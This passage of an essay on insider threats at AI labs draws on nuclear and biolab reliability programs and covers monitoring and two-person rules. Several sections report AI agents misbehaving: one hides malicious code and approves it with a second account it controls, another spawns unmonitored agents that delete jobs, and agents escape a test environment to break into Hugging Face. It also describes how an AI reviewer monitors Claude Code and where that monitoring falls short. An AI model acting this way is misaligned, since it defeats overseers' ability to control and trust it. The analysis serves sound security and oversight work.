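Whether those 28 are false alarms depends on what the program is for. A technician who drinks before handling a warhead is dangerous, so removing them is right even if they would never sell a secret. An AI lab would gain less from such removals, because an engineer who has been drinking is unlikely to cause a disaster.

The fall in the 1980s also shows that the rate is a poor measure of colleagues' vigilance. Abrams considered whether monitoring had become lax but found no evidence that it had. He attributed most of the decline to the military's introduction of drug testing and "zero tolerance" in 1981, after which drug use fell and there were fewer drug users to remove.

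Abrams (1986) argued in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that thousands of unstable people handled the weapons. In the 1991 article, Abrams inferred from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least that many unstable people were in the force at any one time. That doesn't follow, because someone who loses certification for a poor attitude isn't necessarily unstable, and we can't tell from the number of people removed in a year how many unstable people remain.

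A 3% annual rate of losing certification is high for the people in the program. If the risk stayed the same every year, someone who spent ten years in the program would have about a 26% chance of losing certification. People who know this have a reason to hide a drinking problem or avoid a psychiatrist, and their friends have a reason to help them hide it.

The paperwork seems more manageable. The Air Force estimated that its bases spent nearly 38,000 hours in 2012 running the program for just over 12,000 people, or about three hours each. At that rate, a program for 50 people at an AI lab would take about 160 hours a year. But reviews that the Defense Department commissioned in 2014 found the programs too complex and burdensome, according to GAO. Frequent inspections had made units focus more on passing the next inspection than on whether their people were reliable. Inspectors have since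 put less weight on auditing records and more on talking through realistic scenarios.

### Warnings that didn't reach the commander

Men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held personnel reliability certification, were involved in several violent incidents in 1989 and 1990. Abrams describes warning signs in two of these incidents that should have reached a commander.

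Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine who guarded the weapons, killed himself on duty in January 1989. For several weeks he had injured himself, talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. If someone had reported this behavior, he would have been removed from the program and perhaps treated. A year later, Shyam Drizpaul, who helped operate the missile systems on the submarine *Michigan*, killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, and then himself. The Navy learned afterwards that people had known he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

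In a third case, Tommy Metcalf, a missile technician, murdered an elderly couple in July 1989, but a Navy review of his records reportedly found no problem with his screening.

These crimes had nothing to do with stealing or using a nuclear weapon. But they show that people can stay silent about alarming behavior even when they live together on a submarine, have a duty to report it and know what their colleague has access to.

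Colleagues may also share in the misconduct. In 2014 the Air Force decertified at least 34 nuclear missile launch officers over cheating on a monthly test of how to operate the missiles. The Associated Press (2014) reported that a drug investigation uncovered the cheating. Each officer had a duty to report the others, but any who had cheated would also have exposed themselves by reporting.

### Bruce Ivins and the biology laboratories

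In the fall of 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested the evidence. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did it, and that his main aim was to revive interest in the threat of anthrax rather than to kill.

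A panel of behavioral experts later studied Ivins's psychiatric records and concluded in a 2011 report that his long history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known of it. The panel also concluded that the Army could have obtained the records. Some people outside the official process knew more than his employer. In 2000, he had described bouts of paranoia in emails to a friend who used to work with him, and had told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman.

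The panel's findings support the kind of medical review that the nuclear program uses. But the panel members knew whom the FBI blamed when they read the file, and psychiatric histories are very common. Abrams reports about 96,000 psychiatric diagnoses in the Army alone during the 1980s. Hardly any of these soldiers can have later done anything like what Ivins allegedly did. A plan to poison someone is much rarer than a diagnosis and a far better reason to suspend access.

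The case led to a debate about whether every laboratory that handles dangerous microbes should have a reliability program. Supporters could point out that a single scientist may be able to cause an epidemic or a panic. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national program. It found too little evidence of such programs' effectiveness to justify the burden on research, and little evidence that personality tests predict misconduct. It also worried that intrusive checks would drive good scientists out of the field. The board preferred to strengthen laboratories' culture of responsibility so that scientists would feel able to raise concerns about one another.

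The government eventually chose something in between. Rules issued in 2012 required laboratories with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to set up ways for staff to report concerns about themselves and their peers. Each laboratory could design much of its own system.

AI labs resemble biology laboratories more than missile bases in some ways. Both employ civilians who can easily find work elsewhere, and both protect something that is easy to copy. A scientist can grow a dangerous culture from a sample so small that no one would notice it was gone, whereas a missing warhead would be much easier to notice.

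### "Not in my organization"

Bunn and Sagan argue that employers that select their staff carefully are especially prone to believe that insider threats are other organizations' problem. Casinos and diamond mines expect some workers to steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear facilities stress their staff's loyalty, partly to keep up morale, and their managers can come to trust that loyalty too much. An AI lab that hires a small share of its applicants and talks a lot about its mission could easily make the same mistake.

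Their most striking example is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In June 1984 she ordered a military operation against Sikh separatists and began to receive death threats. Her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. When officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, she refused, because excluding people for their religion would undermine her claim to lead a secular country. That October, two of the guards killed her. One of them, Beant Singh, had guarded her for years and was her favorite.

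Gandhi had a good reason not to judge guards by their religion, and most of them were presumably loyal. The more useful lesson from Singh's case is the "halo effect" that Bunn and Sagan warn of, in which people assume that someone they like is also trustworthy, as Klaus Fuchs's friends did.

The two guards also acted together. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of insider crimes involved a conspiracy among insiders. A colleague can't serve as an independent observer of an accomplice. Coercion is also hard to observe. In 2004, thieves who stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast held the families of two bank employees hostage and forced the employees to help. (Prosecutors later accused one of the two of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.)

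Even when colleagues report a concern, a manager may transfer the person instead of dealing with it. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing in front of classmates and supervisors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. In a panel discussion published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the political scientist Amy Zegart said that several people reported him and two called him a ticking time bomb. The Army still transferred him to Fort Hood, and the officer who arranged it told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst." The Army was short of psychiatrists, and its promotion forms left little room for such concerns. Detailed notes on his behavior stayed in local files, which each unit threw away when an officer moved on.

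Too many false alarms can cause security staff to miss a real threat, just as too few reports can. In 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. A security office that receives many trivial reports about divorces and bad moods could similarly start to overlook serious ones.

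### The sabotage at Doel

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in northern Belgium, and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. The saboteur also turned the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed". About 65,000 liters of oil ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine seized up. It is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so the reactor wasn't damaged, but repairs and lost production cost nearly €140 million, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported ten years later.

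Belgium's nuclear regulator thought a worker had probably sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*. Investigators first focused on terrorism but also considered an employee with a grudge. More than five years after the sabotage, prosecutors were still asking the public for help and released a composite portrait of a suspect, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*.

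The authorities never identified the culprit, and they closed the file in 2022. BRF explains that too many people could have done it. The plant hadn't closely limited each worker's badge access to the areas that worker needed, and it had too few cameras near the valve. There is no sign that the authorities have since reopened the case.

In the months after the sabotage, the plant reportedly dismissed about 60 people over security concerns, some of whom seemed to have adopted extremist views. At most one of them was the saboteur, who may instead have kept working there. More precise badges and a few cameras would probably have helped the investigators more than suspecting more employees.

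### Whether the programs prevent theft or sabotage

None of the research described here shows that a reliability program prevented a theft or sabotage. Abrams counted removals, GAO examined how the military services had changed their rules, and Bunn and Sagan collected failures. In the 2017 panel discussion, Sagan recalled that when he and Bunn began their work, the field "lacked good, empirical work on insider threats".

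Prevention is hard to measure because serious attempts are rare and nobody can observe what a person who lost access would have done with it. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, but guards, locks and codes also protect the weapons, so it is impossible to tell how much colleagues watching each other has contributed.

Reporting is easier to measure. An AI lab could ask a trusted employee to break a security rule harmlessly in front of coworkers, for example by asking to borrow someone's login, and count how many coworkers report it within a day. Bunn and Sagan caution that staff behave differently when they know about a test, so only a few people could know in advance. If two of ten witnesses reported the request, the lab would know not to rely on its staff to report an insider who did the same.

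## Monitoring staff and limiting what one person can do

A lab that can't count on its staff to report one another has two other options that don't require anyone to judge a colleague's character. It can record what people do on its computers and look for signs of theft or sabotage, or it can arrange the work so that nobody can do great harm alone.

### What software records and flags

Company computers can record who logged in and from which device, what files they opened, what commands they ran, and how much data they sent and where. Security software collects these logs in one place and searches them using rules and anomaly detection.

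A rule flags a specific event, such as someone copying model weights to an unapproved storage account. A well-chosen rule rarely flags innocent people, but it catches only what its author thought of. Anomaly detection can catch more, because the software learns what is normal for a person or team and flags large departures from it. Suppose an engineer downloads 20 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 60 gigabytes is eight standard deviations above the average, so the software flags it. The engineer may be stealing something, or may have started a new project. People at AI labs often change projects and move large files, so much of what looks unusual is innocent. Anomaly detection can also miss sabotage, which may not look unusual.

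False alarms add up because the software checks everyone every day. With 1,000 people and 250 working days, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per person per day produces 250 false alarms a year, or one per working day. If two untrustworthy insiders each set off one alarm, those two alarms make up about 0.8% of the total. A small team can check one alarm a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the team would get ten a day and might grow as tired of them as the guards at Y-12 did.

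### Artificial tests and real work

Researchers rarely get a real company's logs with a reliable list of which employees were stealing, so they often test detection software on artificial data. CERT, the computer security center that worked on the sabotage study, publishes logs of an imaginary company for this purpose. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious.

That is 35 times the 0.2% base rate used here, which makes software look much better than it would in a real office. Suppose a program flags 90% of malicious employees and 5% of the others. In the artificial company, about 58% of the people it flags are malicious. In a lab where 0.2% of staff are untrustworthy, only about 3.5% of the people it flags would be. Its error rates would probably also get worse, because simulated thieves do only what the designers thought of and their simulated colleagues have more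 orderly habits than real people. A lab choosing such software will learn more by running it on its own logs for a month and counting the alarms than by looking at a benchmark score.

### AI models as reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows a similar gap between tests and real work. Many of the company's staff write code with Claude Code, an AI assistant, and a second AI model reviews some of the assistant's edits and commands. The reviewer looks for harmful actions by the AI rather than by the employee, but a lab could review people's actions in much the same way. In an early trial, Anthropic gave the reviewer examples of harmful behavior:

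| Test material | Number of examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simulated attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Simulated attacks from other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The most realistic test was also the smallest, with only five attacks. A reviewer that caught only 55% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five.

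In real use, the reviewer flagged about 10,000 items a week. Neither it nor the staff had found any action that would contribute significantly to the serious kinds of sabotage that worried Anthropic, so almost all of these flags must have been false alarms or minor problems. Another model filtered out common false alarms and summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the filter in this trial, and the reviewer checked only a sample of the activity, so we can't infer from the 91% what share of harmful actions would have reached a human.

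AI review is useful mainly because a model can read the content of someone's work. Anthropic also uses a model to compare the stated purpose of a code change with what the change does. An anomaly detector can't do this, and a human reviewer needs time and expertise to do it well. But the check mostly covers infrastructure code, because researchers are less consistent about merging their code into the main codebase. This gap matters because someone tampering with training might well work in research code.

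Anthropic aims to go much further by logging all critical AI development and using AI to look for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", according to its August 2026 risk report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi thinks the company is not close to achieving this.

The August report gives some reason to agree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of that report, describes an employee whose AI use wasn't logged and who set an agent to work on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. A theft under the same conditions might have gone unnoticed.

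A staff member of METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several new problems, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that the monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

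A lab that uses its own models to review staff also has to protect those models from the staff, because an insider with training access might be able to tamper with them.

### Fewer people with access

A lab can lower its risk without identifying a single untrustworthy person. If a share p of staff are untrustworthy, and they are independent of one another, the chance that a group of N people includes at least one is

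**1 − (1 − p)^N**

To get the chance that it includes at least two, subtract the chance of exactly one:

**1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)**

With p at 0.2%, this gives:

| People with access | Chance of at least one untrustworthy person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 6% | 0.2% |

The last row is close to the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts wanted. Screening achieves much less. The integrity test from the earlier example rejects 22% of untrustworthy applicants and 10% of trustworthy ones. If a lab used it to choose all 1,000 people, the chance that at least one was untrustworthy would fall only from 86% to 82%.

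The calculation assumes that the people who keep their access are no more likely to be untrustworthy than those who lose it. This may be too optimistic, because a foreign intelligence service that would have spread its efforts over 1,000 people can concentrate on the remaining 30, which would raise the share it recruits. Cutting access still helps, because the lab can protect and monitor 30 people much more closely than 1,000.

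### Caps on outgoing data

Capping how fast data can leave a protected network slows the theft of frontier model weights because the files are so large. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection for a data center, but about 18 days at 10 megabits per second. xAI says it took roughly that long to discover the copying it accuses Xuechen Li of, so even a slow review of the logs would give a company a chance to stop the transfer before it finished.

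A cap on data transfers has to leave room for legitimate traffic, and the lab needs a separate procedure for when it has to move a model. Caps don't prevent sabotage, which requires no large transfer, and they do little to protect research ideas, which take up very little space.

### The two-person rule

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. One engineer might write a change to the training code, another approve it and a third run it, while a separate team keeps the logs. Unlike at Trenchant, the team that investigates leaks should also not report to anyone who could be a suspect.

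The simplest version is a two-person rule, which requires a second authorized person to approve or witness a sensitive act, such as copying the weights or changing the training data. An insider can often choose whom to ask, so the chance that the whole group includes at least two untrustworthy people is a more useful figure than the chance that two people picked at random both are. If 0.2% of staff are untrustworthy, the chance for a random pair is 0.002², or four in a million. For a group of 100 people with access, the rule reduces the chance that someone is in a position to do harm from 18% to 1.7%.

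The 1.7% figure is probably too low overall, because it assumes that untrustworthy people are independent of each other and that honest colleagues never approve a harmful request. It is too high in one respect, because two insiders working for different countries may never find out about each other.

Insiders aren't always independent of one another. Friends or relatives recruited some of the spies in Herbig's study, and a recruiter who wins over one employee can ask for an introduction to another. Bunn and Sagan cite a figure of 10% for the share of insider crimes that involve conspiracies. That share might be higher at a lab with a two-person rule, since a thief there has more need of an accomplice. Someone can also coerce two employees by threatening both their families.

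Honest colleagues can be careless too. Anthropic's staff are supposed to review many of Claude Code's commands before it runs them. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers stop being careful when almost nothing they see is malicious. Most users also let Claude Code change code without asking. Staff would probably scrutinize a request from a friend at work even less, since refusing it could seem like an accusation.

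Conspiracy and carelessness have the same effect on the arithmetic. Let q be the chance that an insider who would otherwise be acting alone gets a second approval anyway, from an accomplice or from a colleague who doesn't look closely. For 100 people, the chance of exactly one untrustworthy person is 16.4%, so the total risk is

**1.7% + q × 16.4%**

| q | Chance that someone is in a position to do harm |
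|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 18.1% |

The rule is worth having even if half the harmful requests get through, but most of its value depends on the second person paying attention. A lab can measure q by occasionally sending approvers a harmless request that they should refuse. It can also keep the number of requests low enough for approvers to read each one, and require them to write down why the access is necessary.

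Copying weights is fairly easy to review, because few people have a good reason to do it. Training changes are harder to review, because an approver who doesn't understand what a new dataset will teach the model can confirm only that somebody wants to add it. The approver for these changes has to be an expert, and the lab has to give that person enough time to review them.

The rule also needs to require two people, not just two accounts. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an AI agent proposed a software change containing hidden malicious code and used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Physical security keys and approved devices make this much harder inside a company.

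### What the labs say they do

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights. Three of them closely match the measures above: caps on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and central monitoring that automatically detects anomalies. A fourth prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. The rest include hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software, and hourly logins for people with special privileges. These mainly protect against outsiders who steal a password or infect a laptop.

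*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls, but its public version leaves out caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the second approval, for example, has important exceptions.

The other companies' public documents are less specific about insiders. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage containing sensitive research weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to approved destinations. According to Constantin, it has since reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's scale, for models with particular dangerous capabilities. These are recommendations, so they don't show which controls the company has in place. Meta said in its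 February 2025 Frontier AI Framework that it would restrict a model it judged high-risk to a core research team. The protection this gives depends on the size of the team.

### Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic's ten controls belong to a standard called ASL-3, which the company applies to its more capable models. The standard is meant to protect against most criminals, corporate spies and "unsophisticated" insiders, but it excludes "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic says that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

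Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes a clumsy engineer who can request an hour's access but not a trained spy in the sales department. The exclusion therefore covers the employees who are best placed to steal the weights.

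In November 2025 a dispute broke out over how Anthropic's security policy applies to people at other companies. Anthropic runs its models in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights from that company's machines. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

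Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud data centers as it did everywhere else. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy. He wrote that Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders in May of that year, and that "insider" could include people at partner companies. He also doubted that any of these companies had a team for stealing from its partners. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, putting the chance at about 6% over the next year, but said that everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

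The number of people excluded depends heavily on which reading is right. Habryka had expected the policy to exclude 50 to 100 people, but estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. If 0.2% of such people were untrustworthy, the chance of at least one among those excluded would be between 10% and 18% on the narrow reading and at least 98% on the broad one. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had it. He thought the protections covered partner employees who could reach the machines without that authorization. He also said he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems rather than to weights.

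Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification, but Anthropic's February 2026 report repeats the wording about access to systems. Under either reading, the exclusion applies to Anthropic engineers who have access to those systems.

The August report keeps the exclusion and states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet protect its weights against such insiders or the most capable state hackers. However, Anthropic's policy, as thezvi describes it, recommends that the whole industry ensure that weight theft is not a significant source of catastrophic risk, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because it is spreading its models across more data centers and partly because closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

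### The SL3 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level security scale, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters summarized the report in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, but could not verify the claim. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

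SL3 is the lowest level meant to withstand insiders, so a company just below it might fail to stop even an employee acting alone. But a single rating covers many routes of attack, and the published accounts don't specify where either company fell short, so the weakness could be in defenses against outside hackers.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that neither company was fully at SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and that the government should require them to.

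Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, but the true level could be higher or lower. An outside assessor could overlook a strong control, or fail to notice that a control is weak, for example because staff routinely approve requests without checking them.

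## How strict AI labs should be with their staff

Stricter rules might stop some untrustworthy insiders, but they also burden the far larger number of employees who would never steal anything. These people may wait months for a clearance, give up some privacy or lose a job over a mistaken suspicion. Some will work elsewhere, and some who stay will hesitate to raise concerns. People who want AI labs to be more secure disagree about how much of this burden is worth accepting.

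### Three positions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for government-grade vetting in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays. He wanted security clearances, regular tests of employees' integrity, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He also wanted every researcher to work in rooms built to protect government secrets. He expected AI to decide the balance of military power, so he thought foreign intelligence services would try as hard to steal it as they once tried to steal the design of the atomic bomb.

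The best argument for involving the government is that it knows things a lab can't find out. An intelligence agency may have an applicant's name from an intercepted message or a defector, which a credit check wouldn't reveal. Western officials reportedly knew about Ali Alzabarah before Twitter did. But government vetting is no guarantee, since Ames, Hanssen and Montes all held clearances.

A reliability program would apply similar scrutiny to far fewer people. The lab would give only a few dozen staff access to the weights, certify them, and take them off the work whenever a doubt arose. Its supporters mostly favor only parts of it. Some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens, and the experts whom PERSEREC consulted wanted psychological testing to start with the riskiest jobs. The main argument for the program is that it burdens only the people who could do the most harm. At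 the nuclear program's removal rate of about 3% a year, a lab that certified 30 people would remove about one of them a year. The program protects less well against sabotage, because many people who can't copy the weights can still change training data or code.

Others would keep vetting light and rely on technical limits and an open culture. After the recorder was found at OpenAI, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access. A cap on outgoing data slows a planted spy, a blackmailed engineer and an angry one equally, so the lab doesn't have to tell them apart. In 2009, the American biosecurity board favored a culture of shared responsibility over a national reliability program. But someone has to approve exceptions to the limits, and an open culture also exposes research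 ideas to any spy present.

### What officials and experts have asked for

RAND based its main recommendations, which include an insider threat program and giving fewer people access to the weights, largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and only two specialized in insider threats. RAND warns that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly and may not all have supported every recommendation. Its personnel advice is therefore informed opinion that no lab has tested in a trial.

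Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to protect their most capable models against insiders as well as outside attackers. The chapter calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can, or might reasonably become able to, read or change unreleased weights. It also calls for training on how to recognize and report insider threats. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and the chapter doesn't require anything like a security clearance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

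California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. The requirement covers theft and some kinds of sabotage, but each company chooses its own measures.

The order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Six AI companies signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Rules about who can access the weights would naturally be part of internal controls, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that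 neglected them would be breaking its promise without breaking the law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is the proposal in Congress that deals most directly with staff. It would protect them rather than screen them, by forbidding companies to retaliate against people who report certain AI dangers or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. It seems designed to protect people like the OpenAI employees who warned for years about weak security.

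### What strictness costs

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among researchers at American institutions who had papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A foreign degree doesn't show citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans. But the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so requiring one for everyone with access to the weights would exclude many of a lab's researchers.

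The Justice Department's China Initiative is a warning about searching for spies mainly in one group. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and later also used it to prosecute academics accused of hiding Chinese funding. By late 2021, reporters at *MIT Technology Review* had identified 77 cases with 148 defendants. About 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The conviction figure is low partly because many defendants were still awaiting trial or were outside the country. More tellingly, only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets.

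Some prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative failed. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he found no sign that prejudice drove its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name created a harmful perception of bias.

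*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the China Initiative ended. Of these, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and a background check is much less frightening than a prosecution. But many of the people AI labs want to hire were studying or working at these universities at the time.

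Driving people out can also give a rival the knowledge that security rules were meant to protect. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government revoked his clearance because it suspected him of being a Communist, and in 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile development. A researcher who leaves an AI lab for Beijing after an unfounded accusation would take years of knowledge there without stealing any files.

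Surveillance has subtler drawbacks. In a meta-analysis of 70 samples, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that electronically monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (a correlation of −0.10), slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly more likely to break rules or harm their employer (0.09). The link with misconduct may arise because employers with more misconduct monitor more. But Thiel and colleagues found in an experiment that people who knew they were being monitored cheated more on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. These effects are small and come from ordinary jobs and short tasks. They don't show that monitoring would lead an engineer to steal weights, and using logs to catch even one such theft could easily justify these drawbacks.

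Researchers seem not to have measured whether monitoring makes people at AI labs less willing to report a colleague. Jack Teixeira's colleagues held back what they knew because they expected security officials to overreact. Staff at a lab that punishes minor breaches harshly could hold back for the same reason.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a security measure from retaliation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident.

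News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The first reports were that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

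OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). But it didn't publicly describe any specific violation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

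The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and in posts on X:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
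- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and says she later asked the IT department to remove her access but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

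All three also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company would use the firings as a reason to limit METR's access. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule in good faith while the rules are still changing. The disappearing messages are weak evidence because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and the deleted messages may have included the record that would settle the matter. Wang's account should be the easiest to check because, if it is accurate, OpenAI should have her requests to IT and her message to the executive. The company may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, but until it gives specifics, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

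The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The researchers aren't neutral, but anyone who sees a colleague fired without a clear explanation has a reason to be careful. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, the Democrats also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

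OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of strict security at AI labs, says he wrote a memo about OpenAI's poor security and gave it to the board after a serious incident. OpenAI later fired him for leaking, and he says it told him that it wouldn't have done so without the memo, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. The company has denied that his security concerns led to the firing.

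### Separating disclosure from theft

Some cases are easy to classify. A lab can treat secret changes to training as sabotage, and unauthorized copying of the weights as theft whatever the motive, because nobody needs a copy to show that a company is hiding a danger. A confidential report to a regulator, the board or the employee's own lawyer should be protected, even if it includes internal documents. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects some of these reports. It covers people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

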